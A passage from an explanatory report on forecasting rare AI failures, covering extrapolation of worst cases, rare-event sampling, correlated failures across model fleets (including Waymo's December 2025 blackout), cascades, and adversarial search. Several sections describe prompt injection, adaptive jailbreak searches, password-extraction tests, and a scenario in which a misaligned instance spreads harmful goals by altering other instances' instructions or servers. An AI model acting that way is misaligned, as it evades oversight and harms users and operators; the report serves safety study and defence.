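The straight line can't show that the test missed a group of queries. In the invented test of 1,000 queries above, extending the line gives about a 0.2% chance of at least one failure in 100,000 uses. If the missing group fails half the time, there will be about five failures in those uses. A developer would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of including the group at least once, and well over 100,000 before queries from the group made up most of the top ten and the line reflected them.

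Tests miss more of the expected harm when uses are more varied. Suppose 1% of all uses are risky. If they all share one trigger, 1,000 tests will include about ten of them, and the developer can fix the fault before release. If the same 1% is divided equally among 100 groups, each with its own trigger, 1,000 tests will include on average fewer than ten of the groups. Before any repairs, the expected harm is the same in both cases. After the developer fixes everything the tests could reveal, almost none of that harm remains in the first case and about 90% remains in the second.

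### Making failures easier to forecast

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make the forecast work better, by penalising the gap between the forecast and the true worst cases. A model could also become predictable by failing more often, so they discard any part of an update that would raise an input's risk.

The forecasting method was first tried on a password game. A small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, had a secret word in its system prompt and an instruction never to reveal it. Most of the prompts were hand-designed tricks, but about 1 in 300 was a much stronger attack produced by an optimisation program. The forecast used 44 prompts, which seldom included one of these attacks, to predict results for 891 others, which included about three strong attacks on average.

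After training, the highest chance of leaking a password that had not appeared in training fell by about 40 orders of magnitude. The forecast's typical error fell from a factor of about 57 to less than 2. Ordinary training against leaks was just as safe, but it changed the model's behaviour in everyday conversations more than 100 times as much and improved the forecasts less.

In three runs with a larger model of 8 billion parameters, the typical error fell only from a factor of about 12 to about 9. That model's forecasts were better to begin with, so there was less room to improve.

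The second experiment used a program that finds its way across an eight-by-eight grid. Most grids had no traps, but about 1 in 650 was full of them. The training cut the program's worst losses by more than two-thirds. It reduced the squared forecast error 14-fold, about the same as ordinary training. When a simple correction was applied to the forecasts afterwards, the reduction was 52-fold with this training and 26-fold with ordinary training.

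In both experiments, the training data contained the rare group, so the results suggest that developers can make a known kind of rare failure more predictable. They don't show that this training would help with a group nobody has thought of, which is the usual situation with rare triggers.

Schwarzer and Niekum also looked at tails in WildChat, a public collection of about a million real conversations with ChatGPT. They measured properties such as the length of replies, how toxic a conversation was, and how improbable its text was according to a small language model. The tails differed greatly between measures and between sample sizes. In forecasts from 5,000 conversations to 50,000, the straight line was too low on average for the total improbability of the text. For toxicity it was too high, by about three times as much as luck in the top ten would explain. This is probably because toxicity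 scores have a maximum, so the real tail bends as it nears the maximum while the straight line continues past it. Most of these measures aren't failures, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that developers should check the shape of each tail separately. Schwarzer and Niekum add that the money lost in failures may well have a heavier tail than anything they measured.

### Varied inputs and random answers

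Two kinds of chance contribute to a failure rate. Inputs differ from one use to the next, and most models generate their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. For the office assistant, variety in the inputs explains why the trigger occurs in only one task in a million, and randomness in the answers could explain why the assistant then fails only half the time.

Variation between prompts and variation between answers to the same prompt need different tests. Sampling a million answers to one prompt measures that prompt's elicitation probability very precisely but gives no information about any other prompt. Sampling one answer to each of a million different prompts gives a good estimate of the overall failure rate, but it can't distinguish a patchy system, where one prompt in 1,000 always fails, from a steady one, where every prompt fails once in 1,000 attempts.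 The method of Jones and colleagues deals with both kinds of variation by measuring an elicitation probability for each query and then studying how those probabilities vary between queries.

Making a model's answers less random can remove some failures and make others more frequent. If the model always gives its most likely answer, an input that used to cause a failure 1% of the time will usually stop causing one, and an input that caused a failure 90% of the time will usually cause one every time. The only randomness left is in which inputs the model receives.

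### Estimating small probabilities without waiting for failures

At a failure rate of one in 100,000, ordinary sampling finds about ten failures in a million samples. Researchers have looked for methods that need fewer samples, most of which provoke failures and then correct for the distortion. The standard one is *importance sampling*. It draws answers from an altered model that fails often and weights each failing answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average weight, counting zero for answers that aren't failures, estimates the real model's failure rate.

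Suppose the altered model fails in 100 of 1,000 answers, and each failing answer is 100,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the real one. Each failure then has a weight of 1/100,000. The estimated failure rate is 100 × (1/100,000) / 1,000, or one in a million, from only 1,000 samples. If the real model can fail in ways the altered model never does, the estimate leaves those failures out and is too low.

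For language models, this work began in 2024 with Wu and Hilton's paper, part of a research programme at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. They studied models that always output the most likely token, so only the inputs were random. One of their approaches searched for inputs that produced the rare token, then applied importance weights. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, this approach often finds no such input for the rarest tokens and so estimates their probability as zero. Another approach split the model's internal activations into two parts and combined parts from different inputs, turning n inputs into n² artificial examples. It treats the two parts as independent, and its estimates for the rarest tokens tend to be too high.

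*Estimating Rare Events* presents a method that works in stages. It starts from typical activations, keeps those closest to producing the rare token, generates new ones around them, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept at each stage, so 20 stages that each keep half give about one in a million. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, the staged method was more accurate than the best 2024 method on one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on a two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the 2024 method did better because it mostly overestimated. The 2024 method could therefore be the better choice for a safety audit, where underestimating a risk is worse than overestimating it.

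Other methods from 2026 fix the prompt and study the randomness in the answers. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrowed one from physics in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*. They cut an answer at a random point, let the model rewrite the rest, and kept the new version more often if it was closer to the rare behaviour. They then reweighted the results to recover the true probabilities. They tested the method by estimating how often a tiny model trained on children's stories writes text that is very hard to read. For the rarest texts, their estimates are probably right only to within a factor of ten. The search also found an unexpected kind of failure, in which a story breaks down into one syllable repeated dozens of times. The model gives such text a fairly high probability, even though no person would write it.

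Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared a model's token probabilities before and after safety training. They then moved the probabilities in the opposite direction, past the original model, until failures became common. They measured the failure rate there and used it to estimate the real model's rate, partly by importance sampling and partly by extrapolation. In one example, they had trained a model to compare secret tokens without leaking information through timing, and it failed when it used a plain comparison instead. Two thousand ordinary samples usually contained no failures either before or after training, but they point out that finding none doesn't establish the failure rate. The method requires both versions of the model and works only for failures that become common when the training is reversed.

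Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many answers side by side without altering the model. They pause at intervals to copy the partial answers that seem to be heading towards a failure and drop some of the others, adjusting the weight given to each answer so that the estimate stays correct on average. How much computation this saves depends on how well one can tell early which answers are heading for failure.

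| Source | Where the chance lies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* | Inputs | Covers rates from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion, in models of up to four layers |
| Dorman and colleagues | Answers | Reached probabilities orders of magnitude below those from ordinary sampling, for about the same number of tokens |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Answers | 37 of 41 estimates within a factor of three; about 1,000 labelled answers where ordinary sampling can need hundreds of thousands |
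| Liu and colleagues | Answers | About twice as efficient as ordinary sampling at best, and a fifth as efficient at worst |

The results aren't directly comparable, since the models and failures differ, but the gains clearly vary a lot. Reichherzer and colleagues' method saves the most labelled samples but needs the most access to the model. Liu and colleagues' method works better than two earlier methods when the definition of a failure changes. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition after sampling, their estimates stayed within 15% of the true rate, while estimates from the earlier methods, which had aimed their samples at the original definition, were about 60% too low. Developers often discover new kinds of harm after release, so being able to reuse old samples could be more useful than a twofold saving in labelled samples.

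Dorman and colleagues suggest combining precise estimates for a few prompts with the extrapolation of Jones and colleagues. That would make each elicitation probability easier to measure, but someone would still have to choose the prompts. The office assistant's elicitation probability is already easy to measure. Once a tester recreates the stale session, the storage error and the request to clear out old files, a dozen ordinary runs will show that the assistant deletes the wrong files about half the time. Discovering that those three circumstances matter is harder, and methods that start from a fixed prompt don't help with that.

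## Many copies failing at once

Developers often run thousands of copies of one model at once. A *shared condition* is a circumstance that many copies encounter together. Shared conditions don't necessarily change the average number of failures, but they can greatly change how much harm those failures do.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of an assistant, and each copy fails on one day in 1,000. The average total is the sum of the copies' averages, so it is one failure a day whether or not the copies fail independently. If they do fail independently, most days have zero, one or two failures. If they share one trigger and always meet it together, all 1,000 fail on the same day about once every three years, and none fail on other days.

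Let K be the number of failures in a day. Which fleet does more harm depends on how harm grows with K:

- If every failure costs the same, the two fleets do equal harm on average.
- If harm grows with K², the shared trigger is about 500 times worse. This could happen if each failure also delays the repair of all the others. The average of K² is the square of the mean plus the variance, which comes to about 2 for independent copies. With the shared trigger, K² is a million on one day in 1,000, so its average is 1,000.
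- If only the first failure of the day matters, as when one leaked password opens a whole network, independent copies are worse. They have at least one failure on 63% of days, compared with 0.1% for the shared trigger.

When harm is convex in K, a shared trigger causes at least as much expected harm as any other arrangement with the same mean number of failures. A straight line from the harm done by no failures to the harm done by 1,000 is never below the convex curve between those points. A shared trigger produces only those two outcomes, so its expected harm is on the line, while the expected harm of any other arrangement with the same mean is on or below it. When harm is concave, the curve is never below the line, so a shared trigger causes at most as much expected harm as any other arrangement. This is Jensen's inequality again, applied to the number of failures instead of stress.

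### How much variety protects

Most copies share some triggers and not others. If n copies each fail with probability p, and the correlation between any two copies' failures is ρ, then

average of K² = (np)² + np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With 1,000 copies, a correlation of 0.01 raises the average of K² from 2 to 12, where K is the number of copies that fail at once. Nobody would notice that correlation by watching two copies, since any given pair would fail together about once in 250 years.

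One can think of variety as dividing the fleet into groups with separate triggers. Each copy in the table still fails on one day in 1,000.

| Groups | Copies in each | Days with at least one failure | Average of K² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 10 | 100 | 1% | 101 |
| 100 | 10 | 10% | 11 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 2 |

Variety between deployments therefore reduces expected harm if simultaneous failures make each other worse and the varied copies fail at different times. This can hold even if variety causes some extra failures. If harm grows with K², for example, splitting the fleet into ten groups reduces expected harm unless it makes each copy fail more than about nine times as often. If the harms from failures simply add up, any extra failure increases expected harm.

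Simultaneous failures are also worse when staff are limited, as in the office assistant's outage. If staff can handle five failures a day, about one failure goes unattended every four years when 1,000 copies fail independently, but 995 go unattended in a single day when the shared trigger makes every copy fail at once.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waymo's robotaxis met a shared condition of this kind on December 20, 2025, when a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. The company had 829 cars in the affected area at some point that afternoon or evening. Its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car also sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and waits for the answer.

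Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog. Waymo (2026) gave the timing in a filing to California's utilities regulator. The first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for hours. Around 5 p.m., requests rose far above their usual volume, replies slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its ride service about 55 minutes later.

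According to CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall*, about 70 people are on duty at any time to help Waymo's cars worldwide. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) put the fleet at more than 2,500 cars. That is enough people when few cars need help at once. Suppose they can answer 20 requests a minute. If 18 arrive each minute, cars wait only briefly. If 25 arrive, the backlog grows by five a minute, so after 40 minutes 200 cars are waiting and the next one to request help will wait ten minutes. The stopped cars also block traffic, which can cause more stops.

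The confirmation request was a safety precaution, and Waymo says it had worked well in smaller outages. In a test of one car at one dark traffic signal, the car would have been safe but sometimes a little slow. The harm came from many cars needing help at the same time, and the basic formula for expected harm doesn't account for that.

Waymo logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area. One car can stop several times, and ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so this is not a count of stalled cars, although some press and official accounts have treated such figures as one. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, counts at least 63 cases in which people had to retrieve a car. It also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them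 at the substation. CBS News adds that cars lost contact with their base when mobile service failed, which would be another shared condition. Waymo does not mention this in its accounts.

Since then, Waymo has added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out, so that cars there send fewer requests. Because all the cars run the same software, one fix reaches the whole fleet, whereas a fleet with ten different driving systems might need ten fixes. Spreading the cars across more cities would protect against a local power cut but not against a faulty update. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told reporters that operators need backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. Backup staff would reduce the harm even if all the cars still ran the same software.

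Shared conditions are sometimes predictable. On July 4, 2026, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). Some ran out of power and needed towing.

### Stresses that arrive together

The power cut also put several stresses on each car by darkening traffic signals, clogging the streets and knocking out power at some of Waymo's own facilities. Unlike correlation between copies, correlation between the stresses on one copy can change the average number of failures.

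Suppose two stresses x and y do harm equal to ax + by + kxy. The average harm is then

a × mean x + b × mean y + k × (mean x × mean y + covariance of x and y)

When the stresses tend to coincide, they do more harm if k is positive, because they reinforce each other, and less if k is negative, because each weakens the other's effect. The office assistant's stale sessions and storage errors reinforce each other. But a storage failure so complete that the assistant cannot delete anything would protect the files, and it would prevent the most harm if it coincided with stale sessions.

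Rindi, He and Benedetti‐Cecchi (2022), in *Spatial correlation reverses the compound effect of multiple stressors*, measured such an effect on a rocky shore in Italy. They studied biofilm, a thin living layer, mostly bacteria, that coats the rock. They exposed 48 small plots to 16 combinations of warming (up to 15 °C) and sediment (up to 1.5 centimetres). They then fitted a surface to the results that predicts the amount of biofilm for any combination of the two, and simulated what would happen if heat and sediment tended to fall on the same patches of rock or on different ones.

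A second experiment tested the predictions on strips of three neighbouring plots. In some strips the hottest plot also got the most sediment, and in others it got the least. At high average stress, significantly more biofilm survived when the hottest plot got the least sediment. At low average stress, there was more biofilm when the hottest plot got the most sediment, possibly because a thin layer of sediment keeps the rock moist and releases nutrients.

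The low-stress difference was not statistically significant, but the change in effect between low and high stress was. Each combination had only three strips, and the fitted surface explained only 29% of the variation in the first experiment. So the evidence that separating the stresses helps at high intensity is stronger than the evidence that it hurts at low intensity. This suggests testing AI systems under combined stresses at the intensities that occur in use, since the effect of overlapping stresses can change with intensity.

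### Whether different models make different mistakes

Using several models instead of one makes failures less correlated only if the models fail on different inputs. Suppose three models check every change to a program, and each misses 10% of the faults. If they miss faults independently, all three miss only one in 1,000. If one fault in 20 is undetectable to all three, at least 50 times as many get through, even though each model still misses 10%.

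In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although the two have no publicly stated connection.

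These figures probably overstate how alike the models are, because even unrelated models will often choose the same wrong answer if it is especially tempting. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) allowed for this by using the other models' answers to estimate how tempting each wrong answer was. Across 38 models and ten sets of test questions, pairs of models still shared errors more often than this baseline predicted.

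Tieman and Markou also looked for a way to identify models that fail differently. They compressed pairs of models' answers to open-ended prompts, using the kind of software that shrinks computer files. If two texts compress much better together than separately, they share patterns. After a correction for how often each character appears, the pairs whose writing had the least in common by this measure had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the pairs with the most in common. Differences in the meaning of the answers barely predicted this agreement. The link with compression is modest, but it held on all ten sets of questions.

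Correlated errors limit what voting can achieve. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. (The vote also gave weak models as much say as strong ones, which would lower its score even if their errors were independent.)

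Software engineers encountered this problem before language models existed, in *N-version programming*, where separate teams write their own versions of a program and the versions vote on each output. An experiment by Knight and Leveson showed that independently written versions often fail on the same inputs. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write programs for 224 problems. A vote of five programs raised the share that passed every test from 88% to 91%. This gain was 44% of what independent failures would have produced, and the figure fell to 24% when all five programs came from the same model.

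The models' failures coincided more on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows, than on ordinary inputs, with average excess-overlap scores of 3.39 and 2.04. If this holds generally, mixing models protects least on the unusual inputs that matter most for rare triggers. But the score also rises with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests, so the real difference may be smaller.

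Partial protection can still be valuable. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a vote of three AI-written versions cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also points out that every model in such a group works from the same specification, so an error in the specification can make them all wrong together, however much they differ.

Coming from different companies is weak evidence that two models will fail differently. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model from Google and a Qwen model from Alibaba made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Replacing one system's verdicts with another's improved results by 10 points when their errors overlapped least and by 3 points when they overlapped most, though there were only six comparisons. Retraining the same model with a different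 random seed does little to make it fail differently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Adding the second judge helped about a tenth as much as adding an independent one would have.

The highest correlation comes from forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some of the models' correlation arises because a surprising outcome makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

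These are all common errors, and rare failures could be more or less correlated than common ones. If the office assistant's fault is in the software that restores old sessions, every model that runs on that software may delete the same files, but if the fault comes from a quirk of one model's training, other models may not have it.

### Failures that spread

In the cases so far, each copy failed because of its own circumstances, but copies can also fail because other copies have failed. Suppose the office assistant wrongly deletes some files, then writes in a shared notes file that users don't mind losing old files. Later sessions read the note and delete more files.

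Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, studied this kind of process in crowds that might riot. Each person has a threshold, which here means the share of the crowd that must already be rioting before that person joins in. Let r(t) be the share rioting at time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or less. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t))

and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r.

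Suppose a crowd has 100 people with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins in, then the person with threshold 2, until all 100 are rioting. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody follows. Changing one person's threshold by 1 reduces the number of rioters from 100 to one.

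Granovetter then gave the 100 people normally distributed thresholds with a mean of 25 and varied the standard deviation. With little spread, almost nobody has a threshold near zero, so no riot starts. As the spread grows, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 when the standard deviation passes about 12.2. With still more spread, the number falls towards 50, because the crowd gets closer to an even split between people who will riot whatever the others do and people who never will.

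If AI copies influence one another, variety among them could make a mass failure more likely. A varied fleet might contain a few copies that fail on their own and enough others that easily follow, while a uniform fleet with the same average threshold might contain none that fail on their own. But this reasoning comes from a model in which everyone sees everyone else. Copies that share no notes, code or messages cannot trigger each other's failures, so variety among them doesn't carry this risk.

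Chance strongly affects the outcome near the jump. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, drew random groups of 100 people from a population with a mean threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, nearly everyone ended up taking part in a quarter of the groups. The rest stalled because of gaps in the group's thresholds, like the missing threshold of 1.

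Macy and Evtushenko then made each person slightly unpredictable. The probability of taking part became

1 / (1 + e^(0.2(T − L)))

where T is the person's threshold and L is the percentage already taking part. People now acted against their thresholds about 3% of the time on average, and could also drop out again. One might expect this to make the outcome harder to predict. Instead, every group reached full participation within about 25 rounds, because sooner or later somebody acted early and bridged the gap. Groups of 1,000 got there in about ten rounds, but groups of ten remained unpredictable. Randomness could also start a cascade in groups that had too few people with low thresholds to begin one otherwise.

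Language models' answers are partly random and popular models run in very large numbers, so AI fleets are more like Macy and Evtushenko's large groups of slightly unpredictable people than their small or fully predictable groups. If failures spread between copies at all, a chain that stalls in a small trial could run to completion in full deployment. However, their result comes from a simulation in which each person keeps reconsidering. A copy that reads a bad note once and then finishes its task has far fewer opportunities to join the chain at random.

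### Misalignment that starts in one instance

In 2026, some AI safety researchers argued that *misalignment*, meaning harmful goals or behaviour that a developer did not intend, could spread between instances (running copies) of a model. In their scenario, a model behaves well almost everywhere, but under some rare condition, perhaps an unusually ambitious real-world task, one instance adopts a harmful long-term goal. Tests before release miss this because the condition is rare or arises only in real use. The instance then influences others through shared code, memory files or the internet. A more capable one might alter other instances' instructions or tamper with the servers they run on.

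Long-term goals matter in this argument because an instance with such a goal gains by recruiting other instances to work towards it. Misalignment that arises during use could occur in less capable systems than misalignment present from the start, which a model would have to hide through training and most of its testing.

A simple calculation shows why the spread could matter more than how often it starts. Suppose each misaligned instance passes the behaviour on to R others, on average, before somebody stops it. The expected total is the number that start it, multiplied by

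1 + R + R² + … = 1 / (1 − R)

as long as R is below one. If R is 0.5, spreading doubles the number of misaligned instances, and if it is 0.9, there are ten times as many. If R is above one, the behaviour can keep growing until people intervene or no susceptible instances remain. A developer who measures a failure rate of one in a million in isolated tests learns nothing about R.

The argument assumes that the harmful goal lasts long enough to influence other instances, even though most instances start afresh with each session. It also assumes that those instances are open to the influence and that monitoring misses it. Even its proponents think this is unlikely with 2026 models, which are not reliable or stealthy enough and plan too poorly over long periods. Anthropic's risk report on Claude Mythos Preview considers the possibility and relies on much the same point. Both this point and the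 argument that earlier models never did this become less reassuring as models improve.

The nearest real example is Grok, xAI's chatbot, which for a time in 2025 often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The behaviour seems to have spread partly because the chatbot could read posts about itself. This is some evidence that odd behaviour can pass between instances through public text. But the behaviour was conspicuous and involved no hidden plan, so we can infer little from it about whether a harmful goal could spread unnoticed.

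Developers could measure R without waiting for an incident by writing a harmless odd habit into one instance's notes, such as signing off with an unusual phrase, and counting how many other instances pick it up. Repeating the test with separate memory files for each team would show how much of the spread depends on shared memory. The result would be only a rough guide, because a harmful goal might spread more or less easily than a harmless habit, especially if an instance were trying to pass it on.

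## When an adversary chooses the inputs

So far we have assumed that chance decides which deployment conditions a system meets. But someone who wants a system to fail can search for a trigger and use it. The expected harm then depends on the chance that somebody finds the trigger, which may have little to do with how often it occurs in ordinary use.

Suppose a trigger is present in one input in a billion. The chance that a million ordinary uses include it is

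1 − (1 − 10^−9)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.1%

Suppose a trigger appears in one in a billion ordinary inputs. An attacker who blindly draws a million inputs from the same distribution has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting it. But if the attacker has read about a similar failure elsewhere and tries only inputs that resemble it, the trigger might be 10,000 times as common among them, or one in 100,000. A million attempts would then include the trigger ten times on average, and the chance that they all miss it would be about 1 in 22,000.

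### What replaces frequency

If a trigger makes up a share g of the inputs an attacker tries, finding it takes 1/g attempts on average. At one cent per attempt, a blind search with g at one in a billion costs about $10 million, while an informed search with g at one in 100,000 costs about $1,000. Someone who stands to gain $50,000 would find only the informed search worthwhile. Natural rarity therefore protects a system mainly against people who know nothing about its triggers or have little to gain.

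Feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs to find a trigger. Suppose a trigger requires 30 yes-or-no features to all have the right value, and both values are equally common. About one input in a billion has all 30 right. An attacker who gets the same refusal for every wrong input can only keep guessing. But if the replies show whether each change brought the input closer to the trigger, the attacker can settle one feature at a time and needs at most 31 attempts.

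Real models show this kind of gap. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), campaigns of 50,000 attempts from a fixed stock of attacks succeeded at most 0.2% of the time. A search that adapted to the model's replies succeeded about 5% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and almost 9% against its update, Fable 5.1. The study attributes most of that rise to the update refusing fewer prompts. But the success rate of a kind of attack that needs fewer resources rose from 0.4% to 7.6%, which the study considers a real loss of robustness. So a developer can't assume that a new version is as hard to attack as the last one.

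Once an attacker has found a trigger, using it again costs almost nothing. The expected harm from an attack is roughly

P(someone tries) × P(the search succeeds) × uses before someone stops it × p × h

where p and h are the failure probability and the harm, as before. If an attacker uses the one-in-a-billion trigger 1,000 times, it does as much damage as it would in a trillion ordinary uses.

An attacker can make a rare trigger much more likely by controlling only part of it. A user with a grudge can arrange two of the three circumstances behind the office assistant's deletions by leaving a session idle for more than a day and then asking the assistant to clear out old files. Only the storage error still depends on chance, so the trigger occurs in one attempt in 200, or 5,000 times as often as in ordinary use. If the user waits for an outage, when a quarter of tasks hit a storage error, the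 trigger occurs in one attempt in four.

### The reachable set

The *reachable set* is all the inputs that someone with access to the system is able to give it. A fully informed adversary knows how the system responds to each of them and picks the worst. The expected harm per use is then

the maximum of p(c) × h(c) over all c in the reachable set

The shares q(c) don't appear in this formula, so variation within a fixed reachable set makes no difference to this adversary. Suppose an assistant fails on documents longer than 250 pages and anyone can upload a 300-page document. An adversary can make it fail whether other customers' documents all have 200 pages or range from 50 to 240.

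An adversary loses nothing when the set of possible inputs grows, because all the old inputs are still available. Adding harmless recipe requests halved the office assistant's failure rate per task, but it would not reduce the damage an adversary could do. If the developer also added a tool that orders groceries, the adversary might be able to do more damage.

Shrinking the set of allowed inputs can only help the defender. A firm limit of 240 pages would stop the breakdown for careless users and adversaries alike. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for *prompt injection*, provides some evidence for this approach. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email. The benchmark rewrites its attacks until they get past the defence, which makes them hard to catch with filters that look for malicious text. The two most robust defences it tested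 restrict where each input to a tool may come from. Under this kind of rule, an email could not supply the account number for a payment, however persuasive its wording.

The size of a reachable set is a poor guide to its danger. A user can write anything in the chat, while an outsider may control only one email or web page. In a 2025 competition, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built from 22 models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that 27% of attacks through outside material succeeded, compared with 6% of attacks through the chat. This doesn't contradict the rule about larger sets, because neither of these sets contains the other. The results suggest that letting an assistant read incoming email can add more risk than letting existing users ask about new subjects.

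### Random errors and the nearest failure

Failures that are very rare in ordinary use can still be easy to find, as research on image classifiers shows. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) treated each image as a point in a space with one dimension for every number that describes it (3,072 for a small colour image). They compared how often random noise causes an error with how far away the nearest error is.

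Suppose the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat and lies at a distance d from the image. Noise with standard deviation σ in every dimension causes an error only if it moves the image more than d towards the boundary. Movement in that one direction follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. So

error rate = 1 − Φ(d/σ)

which rearranges to

d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate)

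where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. This is the formula for crossing a fixed limit, with d/σ as the number of standard deviations to the limit.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the nearest failure | Typical length of the noise, as a multiple of that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.3σ | 24 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.1σ | 18 |
| 1 in a million | 4.8σ | 12 |
| 1 in a billion | 6.0σ | 9 |

Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in a billion moves the nearest failure only from 2.3σ to 6σ. In 3,072 dimensions, the noise typically moves an image about 55σ, but almost none of that movement is towards the boundary. An adversary can move the image straight towards the boundary, so a much smaller change is enough to cause a failure.

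Ford and colleagues found that, for several classifiers, the nearest errors they could locate were at about the distance the formula predicts, though the match wasn't perfect. For one photograph of a panda, noise produced a particular wrong label about once in 1,000 tries. The formula predicted an error of that kind at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

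Whatever shape the set of failures has, at least half of all noisy images lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(error rate) of a failure. A flat boundary keeps failures as far away as this bound allows. The bound applies only to images that already contain noise. The distance from a clean image to the nearest failure depends on the boundary's shape, and *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the link between this distance and errors in noise to curved boundaries only if the curvature is limited. Ford and colleagues also report an exception, a classifier of handwritten digits that had become harder to attack with small changes without making fewer errors in noise.

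Later defences for image classifiers made slow progress. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the nonprofit FAR.AI, reports that one of the best mathematically provable defences could guarantee correct answers on 78% of test images against very small changes, but on only 55% against changes three times as large, which people still couldn't see.

The formula doesn't apply directly to language models, so it can't convert a chatbot's failure rate into a distance. Text changes in whole tokens, there is no standard kind of random noise for it, and a small change in wording can completely change the meaning. An attacker who can type anything also doesn't need to keep the changes small.

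A low failure rate can coexist with failures that people find fairly easily, and this does seem to carry over. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later prompt injection competition with 272,000 attempts on 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most robust, with 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts succeeding. Yet people found at least one successful attack on it in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. These attackers could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for, so the rates are higher than one would expect in practice.

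When people repeat the same requests, their success rate usually grows slowly with the number of attempts. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) found in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* that adversarial prompts can change this growth from polynomial to exponential, though it may stay polynomial in stronger models.

### Superhuman Go programs that lost

Programs that play the board game Go are a clear example of systems that are excellent on average but terrible in the worst case. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained other programs solely to beat it. These programs could run KataGo's network on any position but had no access to its weights.

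The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search (looking ahead before each move), and its training took 0.13% as much computing power as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues wrote a rule that stopped this trick completely, then trained a second adversary, which led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and captured the ring.

The second adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo. Yet the adversary otherwise played so badly that it lost to human amateurs.

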